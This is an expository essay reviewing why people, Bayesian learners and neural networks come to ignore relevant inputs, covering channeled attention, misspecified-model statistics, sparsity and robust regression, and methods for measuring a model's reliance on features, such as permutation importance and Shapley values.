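Errors can last even when people face almost no limits on memory or effort. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) assumes that paying attention takes almost no effort, that people can look up any past data they want, and that useful data arrives whatever they do. People ignore only what their own model implies is useless for their decisions. Gabaix's agent also leaves things out, but Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that the true model guides what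 that agent attends to.

In their main example, a patient must decide whether to buy a cold medicine. Half of all colds clear up quickly with or without it. The patient is certain that only 20% clear up quickly without it but is unsure how well the medicine works. A quick recovery is worth $10 and the medicine costs $2. The patient carefully tracks recoveries with the medicine, correctly learns that 50% are quick, and concludes that the $2 medicine brings a benefit of $3. Tracking untreated colds would reveal the error, but the patient thinks there is nothing to learn from them.

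Suppose instead that the patient was unsure whether the untreated rate was 1/8 or 1/4, and that the medicine cost $3. The medicine would be worth buying at the lower rate but not at the higher one, so the patient would have a reason to count the untreated colds. About half of them would clear up quickly, which is more than either rate predicts. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use the term incidental learning for cases like this, where a person discovers a mistake through data they collected for another purpose.

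Their test for whether an error can last compares the probability of the noticed data under the person's model with its probability under the truth. If the first becomes vanishingly small relative to the second as data accumulates, the person discovers the error. Otherwise, the error is "attentionally stable". With full attention, every error they consider would fail this test.

The same reasoning applies to a bagel seller studied by the economist Steven Levitt. Levitt found from the seller's own records that the seller chose sensible quantities but consistently charged the wrong price. The profits would show a mistake about demand at the current price but not one about demand at some other price, which the seller saw no reason to look for.

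Extra knowledge can make this worse. A seller who does not know whether demand is high or low has to compare sales at two prices to find out, and the comparison may reveal that the seller's beliefs about one of those prices are wrong. If the seller already knows the level of demand, they skip the comparison. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which people who were initially given some of the facts about a prediction problem were less likely to use feedback to correct their mistakes.

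They also find that wrongly leaving out a signal can be a more persistent error than wrongly including one, which matters for input sparsity. In a stable environment, a model that omits a predictive signal can persist whatever the person is trying to achieve. A model that includes a useless signal is less likely to last, provided that the person is unsure how useful the signal is, because some goals give them reason to check, and they then find that it predicts nothing. So even if people started with too many variables as often as with too few, the errors that lasted would tend to be omissions.

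### Seaweed farmers

The best-known field evidence comes from seaweed farmers on Nusa Penida, in Bali. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Farmer Decision-Making and Technology Experimentation in Indonesia* describes how they cut raw seaweed into pods and plant them at intervals along the ocean floor. Each farmer chooses the pod size and spacing. Farmers have had many chances to learn what works, because a crop takes only 35 to 40 days and seaweed farming began there in the 1980s.

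However, 86% of the farmers surveyed could not say what size of pod they used or what size they thought was best. They handled the pods every few weeks without keeping track of their size, much as Schwartzstein's student has conversations without recording where they take place.

In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) ran trials to find out how much it mattered that the farmers neglected pod size. The results suggested that the farmers' choice of pod size was especially far from the best one. *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*, from J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty, gives the sample as 232 farmers.

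The farmers had access to the trial data but changed their methods only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationships they had been missing. Because the summaries were based on that same data, this is strong evidence that the farmers had not missed the relationships for lack of data.

It is harder to tell whether the farmers had been held back by a mistaken belief or by the effort of analysis. Farmers who received a summary learned that pod size matters, but they were also spared the work of comparing the results, and some may simply have trusted the researchers' advice. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some farmers only that pod size might matter and leaving them to analyse the results themselves. The survey answers somewhat favour the mistaken-belief account, since knowing roughly how big one's own pods are takes little effort.

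### Which wrong models last

Unlike the agents described so far, the agent in Ba (2021), *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, has a rival model to compare with its own. It uses its current model until the whole history of results is more probable under the rival by some fixed factor, and then switches. It can switch back later by the same rule.

Ba asks which models can survive against every possible rival, including the true one. To survive, a model must support a set of actions and beliefs in which the agent correctly predicts the results of everything it does, though it may be wrong about everything else. The agent's behaviour must also have some chance of settling on those actions, and its initial beliefs must be concentrated close to the beliefs in that set. Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist would fail this test because it expects to sell 6.7 units whenever it charges 10,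 but sells only 2. A rival model with *a* = 42 and *b* = 4 would eventually replace its own.

An investor who is extremely pessimistic about the stock market stays out, puts the money somewhere safe, and gets the return they expected. An extreme optimist buys shares and learns their actual return. The two may be equally wrong at the start, but only the optimist's actions produce the evidence that corrects the mistake.

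In a later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba adds that a simple wrong model with concentrated initial beliefs can be more robust than a complex correct one. For example, suppose a simple model has one possible parameter value, which perfectly predicts everything the agent currently sees, while a complex model has ten equally likely values, only one of which makes the same predictions. After enough data, the simple model makes the history ten times as probable as the complex model does, because the complex model gave nine tenths of its initial weight to values that turned out to be wrong. An agent that switches when a rival model makes the history five times as probable would choose the simple model, even if the complex one was also right about actions the agent has not tried.

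A model can also spread because its users do well, whether or not it fits the data. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020), people with different models play games against each other, and the models whose users get higher payoffs become more common. A wrong model can then invade a population of people with the correct one. He and Libgober construct an especially successful invader whose users think the outcome depends only on their own actions, which resembles an illusion of control.

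For example, suppose that two firms with no costs sell the same product, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both are well informed, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one instead ignores its rival and believes that the price is 6 minus half its own output, it produces 6 whatever the rival does. The well-informed rival's best response is to produce 3, so the price is 3, as the mistaken firm expected. The mistaken firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. Neglecting an important input raises the mistaken firm's profit, but only because the rival knows about the neglect and adapts to it. If both firms made this mistake, each would produce 6 and the price would be zero.

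Finally, several explanations may fit the data equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, considers a worker with a disappointing career who is trying to learn about her ability, *q*, and her circumstances, *c*. In Jin's example, the distance between her model and the data is

$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}q^2\left[(c-d)^2+(q-c)^2\right]$$

where *d* is a constant between 0 and 1. There are two ways to make this zero. Her ability may be zero, in which case her circumstances can take any value. Alternatively, she may have real ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out, which requires both *q* and *c* to equal *d*.

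Bayesian updating favours the first explanation because more of the parameter values near it fit almost as well. After *n* observations, the plausible values are roughly those with *K* below 1/*n*. They form a strip around the line *q* = 0, whose width shrinks like 1/√*n*, and a patch around the point (*d*, *d*), whose area shrinks like 1/*n*. The odds in favour of zero ability therefore grow like √*n*, so a hundred times as much data makes them about ten times as large.

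When ability is zero, circumstances have no effect in this model. The worker therefore comes to believe that one of the two factors is irrelevant, even though her family of models contains the truth. So a preference for explanations with fewer active factors is not, by itself, a sign of misspecification. Jin notes that layered neural networks can also give the same predictions with many different parameter values. But his result is about Bayesian updating, and networks trained by gradient descent may choose differently among equally good explanations.

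### What carries over to neural networks

Ordinary supervised training supplies every input with every example, so it lacks the step that traps Schwartzstein's student. A linear network that starts with the student's beliefs predicts 0.62 for most people and 0.29 for professors, and gives the situation a weight of zero. Gradient descent on squared error changes each weight in proportion to the average of the prediction error times the input. If recreation is coded as 1 and work as 0, this average for the situation is 0.4 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.71, or about 0.22. The weight on the situation therefore rises at the first update, and with enough training the network learns to rely on the situation and ignore occupation.

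Networks with more layers resemble the student's problem slightly more. If an input affects the output through two weights in a row, training changes each weight in proportion to the other. The network therefore learns slowly about that input when both weights are very small, and not at all when both are exactly zero. Engineers normally start training from random weights, so exact zeros are rare. The network is usually more like Schwartzstein's agent whose attention fluctuates, who learns eventually but may take a long time.

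The theories apply more directly when something removes data before training. For example, a network trained on the seaweed farmers' own records would have no column for pod size, because most of the farmers did not know it. The network would attribute the effect of pod size to other variables correlated with it. An engineer might also drop a sensor because it scored low in an early, simplified model. In both cases a person's mistaken belief limits what the network can learn, and longer training would not help.

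A system that controls its own observations could make the same mistake without human involvement. If a greenhouse controller requested outdoor thermometer readings only when it expected them to be useful, a low initial estimate of their usefulness could last indefinitely. Occasional random requests would solve the problem, for the same reason that fluctuating attention does in Schwartzstein's model. A similar problem can arise if the system receives every reading but stores only what its current task seems to need.

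*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) is the closest formal treatment of such systems. In its model, the agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, and its beliefs about how one situation leads to another settle on the best fit to the situations its own behaviour produces. In one example, a worker does not realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are hard to find. Because she mostly searches in bad times, she becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low.

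This worker would have the same problem even if she sometimes turned down an offer to see what happened, because random exploration supplies missing observations but cannot add a variable that her family of models excludes. A network that can represent the missing relationship does not have this limitation, so it is usually better compared to Schwartzstein's student, who could have learned the truth from a complete record.

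## What statistics says about fitting a wrong model

When a family of models leaves out a real relationship, the best-fitting model in that family may ignore an input that matters, but it may also rely too heavily on an input or use dozens where four would be enough.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that, under certain regularity conditions, Bayesian beliefs settle on the best-fitting wrong model, as they do in Esponda and Pouzo's theory. For a linear model with normally distributed noise of constant variance, the best-fitting weights also minimise the average squared error, so the same calculations apply to Bayesian inference and ordinary least squares.

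### Ignoring one input and overusing another

Suppose that *y* = *x*², and that *x* is symmetric about zero. The best weight for *x* in a linear model is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}=\frac{E[x^3]}{E[x^2]}=0,$$

because the cubes of positive and negative values cancel out. The model predicts the average of *x*² every time and ignores *x*, even though *x* determines *y* exactly.

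As with Steinhardt's straight line, the result depends on where the data lie. If *x* is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the covariance and the variance are both 1/12, so the best weight is 1.

A model from the wrong family can also rely on a worse input instead of the right one. Let *x* have a standard normal distribution, and let a second input *z* equal *x*² plus independent noise with the same variance as *x*². The best linear fit to *x*² gives *x* a weight of 0 and *z* a weight of 0.5. A model that could square its inputs would use *x* and ignore *z*, which adds nothing once *x* is known. Both models use one input, so counting inputs would not show which model is wrong.

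Suppose that *y* = *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, where both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. If the model leaves out *x*₂, the weight on *x*₁ rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, because the best linear prediction of *x*₂ from *x*₁ is 0.6*x*₁. Schwartzstein's student similarly attributed the situation's effect to occupation.

If *x*₂ is unavailable, 1.3 is the best weight to use. It gives a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a weight of 1. But if the model is later used where the correlation is −0.6, its error rises to 0.52, while a weight of 1 still gives 0.25. So the reliance ratio for *x*₁ is 1.3 relative to a model that has both inputs, and 1 relative to the best model without *x*₂.

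Leaving out an input can also make another one look useless. If the effect of *x*₂ were −5/3 instead of 0.5, the weight on *x*₁ would be 1 − (5/3) × 0.6 = 0.

### Extra inputs that stand in for the right noise

A wrong assumption about noise can lead a model to use too many inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a regression with 50 inputs, of which only the first four mattered, each with a weight of 0.1. Their candidate models used no inputs, the first input, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every candidate assumed the noise had the same variance everywhere.

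The noise variance differed between observations, although every model in the family assumed it was constant. A coin toss decided whether each observation was "easy", with every input and the output exactly zero, or ordinary, with normally distributed inputs and a noise variance of 1/20. The best-fitting model in the family had the four correct weights and a noise variance of 1/40, the average for the two kinds of observation, so the family was wrong only about the noise.

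Standard Bayesian inference favoured models with too many inputs, and until about 100 observations its squared error was around three times the best achievable. It also overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. When the noise really was constant, it did very well on all three measures. Raising the number of available inputs from 50 to 100 made almost no difference with constant noise, but greatly delayed the recovery with the easy points.

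It is odd that the easy points do any damage, since they lie exactly on the correct regression line. The reason is that a Bayesian prediction averages over the models and weights that are still plausible, and this average can behave unlike any single model in the family. For a given set of inputs and noise variance σ², the variance of the prediction is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+x\,\Sigma\,x^{\top}\right),$$

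where Σ measures the remaining uncertainty about the weights. At an easy point, this uncertainty has almost no effect, because the inputs are zero. At an ordinary point, every input with an uncertain weight adds to the spread. Extra inputs therefore let the averaged prediction imitate noise that is small at zero and large elsewhere, which no single model in the family can express.

The imitation can be quite good. With Grünwald and van Ommen's prior and 100 observations, half of them easy, the 50-input model's predictions have about eight times as much variance at a typical ordinary point as at an easy one. For the four-input model, the ratio is about 1.1. After 1,000 observations, the 50-input model's ratio also falls to about 1.1, because little uncertainty about the weights remains. This helps explain why Bayesian inference eventually recovers, and why recovery takes longer with more inputs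 to choose from.

In the published version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call this "hypercompression". The averaged prediction gives the data a higher probability than the best single model does, even though the individual models in the average are poor. This is a problem for someone who wants accurate weights or a small squared error, but not for someone who only wants to assign high probabilities to the data.

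Their repair is to make the data count for less:

$$\text{new belief}\;\propto\;\text{prior belief}\times(\text{likelihood})^{\eta}$$

With the learning rate η equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, and with η equal to 0 the data have no effect. (This learning rate is different from the one in network training.) Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by trying a range of values from 1 downwards. For each value, it predicts each observation from the ones before it. It scores each model's prediction separately and averages the scores, whereas standard Bayesian methods average the predictions and score the result. Poor individual models therefore count against a value of η even if their average predicts well.

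In one version of the experiment, the inputs were powers of a single number and the correct model used none of them. SafeBayes selected an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it quickly found roughly the right number of inputs, and it was only slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference when the noise was constant. The usual methods for choosing model size, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with the easy points.

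Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their data were "evilly chosen". The effect is smaller when the easy points have a little noise, and with one common prior it didn't appear until the share of easy points went up. Their simulations also can't prove that the failure would persist with unlimited inputs. However, they cite de Heide (2016), who found that SafeBayes did substantially better than standard Bayesian inference on several real data sets, so the problem is probably not confined to artificial data.

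*Semi-parametric local variable selection under misspecification* (2024), however, proves that under certain conditions the probability of models with superfluous inputs falls to zero as data accumulate, although more slowly when the model is wrong. A wrong noise model can therefore favour extra inputs, but it does not always do so, and the effect may disappear with more data.

A smaller η cannot fix every kind of misspecification either. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that if ordinary Bayesian inference and the version with a smaller η both converge, they converge to the same models. For example, when a straight line is fitted to *y* = *x*² and the *x* values are symmetric around zero, both end up with a flat line. SafeBayes helps when a good model is in the family and the averaging prevents Bayesian inference from finding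 it.

Extra complexity can also make up for a wrong shape. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), a standard criterion selected many more than two clusters for data that contained two lopsided ones, because the fitted clusters had to be symmetric and extra ones were needed to capture the lopsidedness. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) shows the number of clusters rising as the sample grows from 40 to 4,000, and describes this as typical under misspecification. These examples show that more data can lead to greater complexity when the model is wrong, although clusters are not input features.

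### A sparse signal in the wrong basis

Engineers often describe a signal as a weighted sum of standard building blocks, which together form a basis. A signal is sparse in a basis if only a few of the weights are non-zero, and dense if most of them are. The same signal can be sparse in one basis and dense in another.

For example, suppose a greenhouse's temperature follows a perfect daily wave for exactly 100 days, and an engineer describes the record using only waves that fit into it a whole number of times. The wave that fits 100 times describes the record completely. If the record runs for half a day longer, the daily cycle fits 100.5 times, and none of the engineer's waves matches it. The waves that fit 100 and 101 times each account for about 40% of the variation. Adding the next wave on either side brings the total to about 90%, and reaching 99% takes roughly 40 waves.

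*Reconciling Compressive Sampling Systems for Spectrally-sparse Continuous-time Signals* (2011) describes a misspecification problem in radio receivers that take few measurements and rely on sparsity to fill in the rest. If the assumed period is slightly off, a signal made of a few tones may need many weights, and the reconstruction may fail. *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search* (Nichols, Oh and Willett, 2014) addresses this by alternating between finding a sparse set of weights for the current basis and adjusting the basis to fit the data better.

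Majumdar (2026) gives a general version in *The Existential Theory of Research*. If a signal uses *k* elements of one basis, then in a generic mismatched basis with *d* elements, almost every such signal has non-zero weights on all *d*. But non-zero weights can be tiny, as most of them are in the greenhouse record. Majumdar also argues that the mismatch raises the number of measurements needed, using a rule that *r* non-zero weights require about *r* log(*d*/*r*) measurements. This formula gives zero when all *d* weights are non-zero, so it can't be used to estimate the number needed in the case the theorem describes.

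This misspecification is unusual because the full set of waves can still reproduce the temperature record exactly, so the family of weighted sums contains the truth. The mistake is the assumption that a few waves are enough. A learner without that assumption would use many waves, while one with a strong preference for sparsity would keep only the largest few and leave some error. The number of waves a learner uses therefore depends on its preference for sparsity as well as on the basis.

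### When there is too little data

Leaving out a relevant input can improve predictions even when the full model is correct. Suppose an input has a true effect of 0.1, and both the input and the noise have variance 1. Dropping the input adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error. Keeping it means estimating its effect from *n* observations, which adds about 1/*n*. Dropping the input therefore gives better predictions when *n* is below about 100.

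A modeller can also keep the input but shrink its estimated effect towards zero. If effects of about this size are typical, the best multiplier is 0.01/(0.01 + 1/*n*), which is one third at *n* = 50 and two thirds at *n* = 200. The table shows the error each choice adds.

| Observations | Drop the input | Use the full estimate | Shrink the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
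| 200 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

With 50 observations, the model that omits the input is misspecified but still predicts better than the correct model fitted by least squares. So if a system drops an input and does well as a result, its wrong model may be a consequence of scarce data rather than the reason it dropped the input.

Psychologists have found similar "less is more" effects in simple rules of thumb. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that such rules can predict well because they ignore information. For example, a person using the take-the-best rule to judge which of two cities is larger checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides using the first clue that differs between them. When examples are scarce, the rule can predict new cases better than a regression on all the clues, because the regression weights vary a lot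 from one small sample to the next.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reply in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* that ignoring information is not why these rules work. They prove that take-the-best, and a rule that just counts the clues on each side, are limiting cases of Bayesian inference as the prior becomes infinitely strong. Ordinary regression is at the opposite extreme. In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength did better than both extremes, as the shrunken estimate does in the table.

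*To select or not to select* (2026) reports a similar result for Bayesian models more broadly. With suitable priors, large models usually predicted new data at least as well as smaller models chosen from the same set, and when they did worse, the difference was usually negligible. Scarce data is therefore a good reason to respond weakly to an input, but a less convincing reason to ignore it completely, unless reading it takes a lot of resources or the only alternative is an unshrunken estimate.

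If the problem was too little data, adding more from the same conditions should raise the average reliance ratio towards 1, as in the example, where it rises from one third to two thirds. But Grünwald and van Ommen found that with a wrong noise model, more data can first increase the number of inputs in use and later reduce it, so greater reliance after adding data is not enough to show that the model was right.

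### Distrusting the inputs

A designer who does not trust the recorded inputs may have good reason to prefer a sparse model. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, consider a table of data with one column for each input and one row for each observation. They allow each column to contain errors of up to a fixed total length, *c*, and look for the weights that do best under the worst possible errors. They prove that

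$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le c_i}\Big\|b-\sum_i (a_i+\delta_i)w_i\Big\| \;=\; \Big\|b-\sum_i a_iw_i\Big\|+\sum_i c_i|w_i|,$$

where *b* is the column of targets, *a* is a column of inputs, δ is the error in that column, and *w* is its weight. The double bars measure length, the square root of the sum of squares.

The proof is short. An error of length *c* in a column with weight *w* changes the predictions by at most *c*|*w*|. In the worst case, the errors in every column push the predictions directly away from the targets, so the lengths of these changes add to the length of the original prediction error. For example, suppose the prediction errors have a length of 3, the weights are 2 and −1, and each column may be wrong by 0.5. The worst case is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5.

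The extra term is the absolute-value (L1) penalty that produces soft thresholding, so guarding against these errors gives some inputs a weight of exactly zero. For example, a model might have a single input, with the input and target both centred and scaled to a length of 1. If *c* is 0.2 and the correlation between them is 0.15, the input gets no weight, because an error of the permitted size could remove the correlation. For several inputs, Xu and colleagues similarly prove that an input gets zero weight if a permitted error could make it unrelated to the target and to all the inputs in use.

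A designer gets a sparse model by assuming that each input could be wrong separately and in the worst possible way. Other assumptions about the errors do not lead to sparsity. If the columns share a single limit on their total error, the penalty becomes a multiple of √(Σ*w*²), which generally shrinks the weights without dropping inputs. If the errors are random and independent, and the designer cares about the average squared error, they add their variance times Σ*w*² to that average. This is the squared penalty from Gabaix's first case, which also drops no inputs.

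This is one case where a mistaken belief does produce input sparsity. If the sensors are accurate, a designer who allows for large errors in each one has the wrong model of the data and will ignore useful inputs. The sparse model may be the sensible choice if the sensors really are that unreliable.

Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that encourages sparsity in this way cannot be stable, so a small change to the training data can have a large effect on the result. For instance, when two inputs are nearly identical, an L1 penalty may put all the weight on one of them, and changing a few observations can move it to the other. Which input is neglected may then reveal little about the designer's or the model's assumptions.

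Ordinary network training reduces the average error on the inputs as recorded, without guarding against the worst errors those inputs could contain. Engineers can add this protection by training on deliberately altered inputs. In a linear model where every reading may be wrong by up to ε, the worst-case absolute error is the usual absolute error plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is again an L1 penalty. If a network trained without such protection ignores a sensor, guarding against input errors cannot be the reason, and other causes become more likely, such as gradient training's bias toward some features over others.

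## Measuring reliance by changing or scoring inputs

Researchers have to establish that a network ignores a sensor before they can ask why. Probes and activation patching require access to the network's internal activations, but many methods need only its inputs, outputs and gradients. Some of these methods change an input and record how the output changes. Others, called attribution methods, give each feature a score, which is useful when researchers don't know which feature to test. Different attribution methods can give very different scores, even for a network simple enough to write on one line.

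### Changing an input

The most direct method is a single-feature counterfactual. A researcher replaces one feature's value *x*ⱼ with another value *x*ⱼ′, leaves everything else alone, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_j = f(x_1,\dots,x_j,\dots,x_n)-f(x_1,\dots,x_j',\dots,x_n)$$

Changing a feature of the input and comparing the model's outputs applies the definition of reliance directly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical cancer classifier trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that adds a small timestamp to its images. Anyone who knows about the timestamp can run the classifier on the same X-ray with and without it, but someone has to think of the timestamp first.

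The same comparison works for text. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a language model receives a question and a piece of information that points to a particular answer, then must state which information it relied on. The paper checks this statement against the information's measured influence. The model can omit information that changed its answer, or name information that did not. A model that always names the information, or never does, scores 0.50, so a model's statements are informative only if they score above 0.50.

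Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature that has a backup. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two sensors reads 1, and both currently read 1. Changing either reading alone has no effect, but changing both silences the alarm. Zhou and colleagues point out that tests that remove features one after another have this problem, since whichever sensor is removed first looks useless.

Permutation importance extends the comparison to a whole data set. The researcher shuffles one feature's values between examples, so that each example gets a value from another, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

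$$I_j = \text{average loss with feature } j \text{ shuffled} \;-\; \text{average loss on the original data}$$

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's average loss when the values of one feature are shuffled. For a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error as the loss, it equals 2*w*² times the variance of the feature, where *w* is the feature's weight. It measures damage to accuracy, which is not quite the same as reliance. Suppose a greenhouse network adds half the reading of a broken sensor to every forecast. Shuffling the readings changes every forecast, but it only replaces one irrelevant number with another, so the average loss stays the same and the importance is zero. To measure reliance, a researcher should record the change in the output instead.

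In removal and retraining, the researcher deletes a feature from the data, trains a new network, and compares the two networks' accuracy. This mainly shows whether the data contain a substitute for that feature. As Zhou and colleagues note, the original network might use only *x*₁ while one retrained without *x*₁ reaches the same accuracy with *x*₂, and the test would then wrongly suggest that the original network never needed *x*₁.

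Researchers can also build inputs in which two cues disagree, such as a picture of a star in a corner where the training pictures had moons. Comparisons of texture and shape in image classifiers use this design. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used it to score classifiers that estimate age from hand X-rays. They put a hospital tag on the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They then took X-rays that the classifier had placed in other age groups, added the tag, and counted how often the classifier switched to the pre-puberty group. They treated a classifier as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as not relying on it if the switching rate was below 10% for every cue and class they tested.

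Testing a network on inputs where two cues conflict shows which cue has more influence, but not whether the network ignores the other. Suppose a network adds 3 points if an X-ray has the tag, then adds 2 if the anatomy looks pre-pubertal or subtracts 2 if it doesn't, and assigns the X-ray to the pre-puberty group if the total is positive. Every X-ray with the tag is assigned to that group, just as it would be if the network ignored anatomy. But when there is no tag, this network classifies the X-ray by anatomy alone.

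### Scoring every input at once

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ, which gives the effect of a very small change in each feature. One backward pass through the network calculates it for every feature. However, it can miss large effects. Suppose the output equals a reading up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At a reading of 2, the gradient is zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if the reading dropped to 0.

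Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *b*, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. All the features' scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. A feature at its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black baseline a black pixel can never look important.

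Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are features, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are available. Each feature's value is the average amount it adds as the features join one by one, over every possible order. With two features, the value of the first is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

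For the alarm with two active sensors and a baseline of zero, each sensor gets a Shapley value of 0.5, so Shapley values reveal the backup, which can't be detected by changing one sensor at a time. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so popular software such as SHAP usually approximates the values.

The definition doesn't specify how to handle the features outside *S*. Interventional Shapley values replace them with baseline values, or with values drawn from the data independently of the features in *S*. Conditional Shapley values average over the values those outside features are likely to take given the features in *S*.

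### Two copies of one feature

The choice matters most when features carry the same information. Suppose *f* = *x*₁, *x*₂ is an exact copy of *x*₁, both equal 1, and the baseline is 0.

*v* is 0 with no features available, and 1 with *x*₁ alone or with both features. The two kinds of Shapley value use different values of *v* when only *x*₂ is available. The interventional calculation sets *x*₁ to its baseline, so *v* is 0 and the Shapley values are (1, 0). In the conditional calculation, *x*₂ = 1 implies that *x*₁ = 1, so *v* is 1 and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

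| Method | Score for *x*₁ | Score for *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one feature with 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise in error after removal and retraining | 0 | 0 |

Changing *x*₂ alone never changes *f*, so *f* does not rely on *x*₂. Of the two kinds of Shapley value, only the interventional one correctly measures reliance. Conditional values depend only on how the function behaves on inputs that occur in the data. On those inputs *x*₁ equals *x*₂, so the functions *x*₁, *x*₂ and their average all get conditional values of (0.5, 0.5), even though they rely on different inputs.

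Conditional Shapley values can credit an unused feature even when it is an imperfect copy of a used one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same function with two binary features, where *x*₂ matches *x*₁ with probability *p*. If both values of *x*₁ are equally common and *p* is 0.9, the conditional values when both features equal 1 are 0.3 for *x*₁ and 0.2 for *x*₂, while the interventional value of *x*₂ is still zero.

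Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that the interventional approach is the right way to drop a feature. Similarly, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes that conditional averaging turns correlations in the data into effects that do not exist. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a rival view in which a feature deserves credit for the information it carries, even if the function never uses it. Conditional values are useful when, for example, someone checking a loan model for indirect discrimination wants to know how well its decisions track a characteristic that it does not receive as an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which kind they are, and cites a catalogue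 of at least four.

When two features are interchangeable, retraining can change which one a model uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that relies mainly on income after one training run and on the ratio of debt to income after another. They report unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Their example and sample code use gradient-boosted decision trees, so the figure may not apply to neural networks. The instability may come from real differences between the trained models rather than measurement error, so a claim about what a training method tends to produce needs measurements on several trained networks.

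### Inputs unlike any in training

The interventional calculation for the two copies uses the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. This is harmless for a formula such as *f* = *x*₁, but a trained network may output almost anything on inputs unlike its training data. For example, the function *g* = *x*₁ + 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂) equals *x*₁ on every training example. If the features have variance 1, shuffling *x*₂ raises the squared error of *g* by 200. The function does respond to *x*₂, but its output differs from *x*₁ only when the copies differ.

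*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that permutation importance tests a model on inputs unlike its training data whenever features depend strongly on each other. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ usually rise together, few or no training examples have a low *x*₁ and a high *x*₂, but shuffling creates many. In greenhouse data, for example, shuffling could pair bright sunshine with midnight.

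*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a statistical test for detecting permutation scores that are unreliable because of extrapolation, but it does not supply a better score. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three alternatives that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation. Conditional model reliance draws each replacement from the values that are plausible given the other features. Knockoffs are artificial features that preserve the correlations of the real ones without adding information about the target. Accumulated local effects add up the results of many small changes to a feature, each between values close to those in the data.

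Drawing plausible replacements requires a second model of how the features vary together, and that model can also be wrong. Realistic replacements may also be too similar to the original values to reveal whether the network uses a feature. If two normally distributed features with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of one given the other is only about 0.1. If the two features are exact copies, the only plausible replacement for *x*₁ is its current value, so a network that depends entirely on *x*₁ would seem not to use it.

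Another approach is to include altered inputs in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes and the model has trained on inputs with such changes. If the method hides words, for example, the model must have seen text with hidden words during training. The model then doesn't have to extrapolate to the altered inputs, but this approach can't be used on a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way. It can also change which features the network relies on, since a network trained with *x*₁ sometimes missing may learn to use *x*₂ as a substitute.

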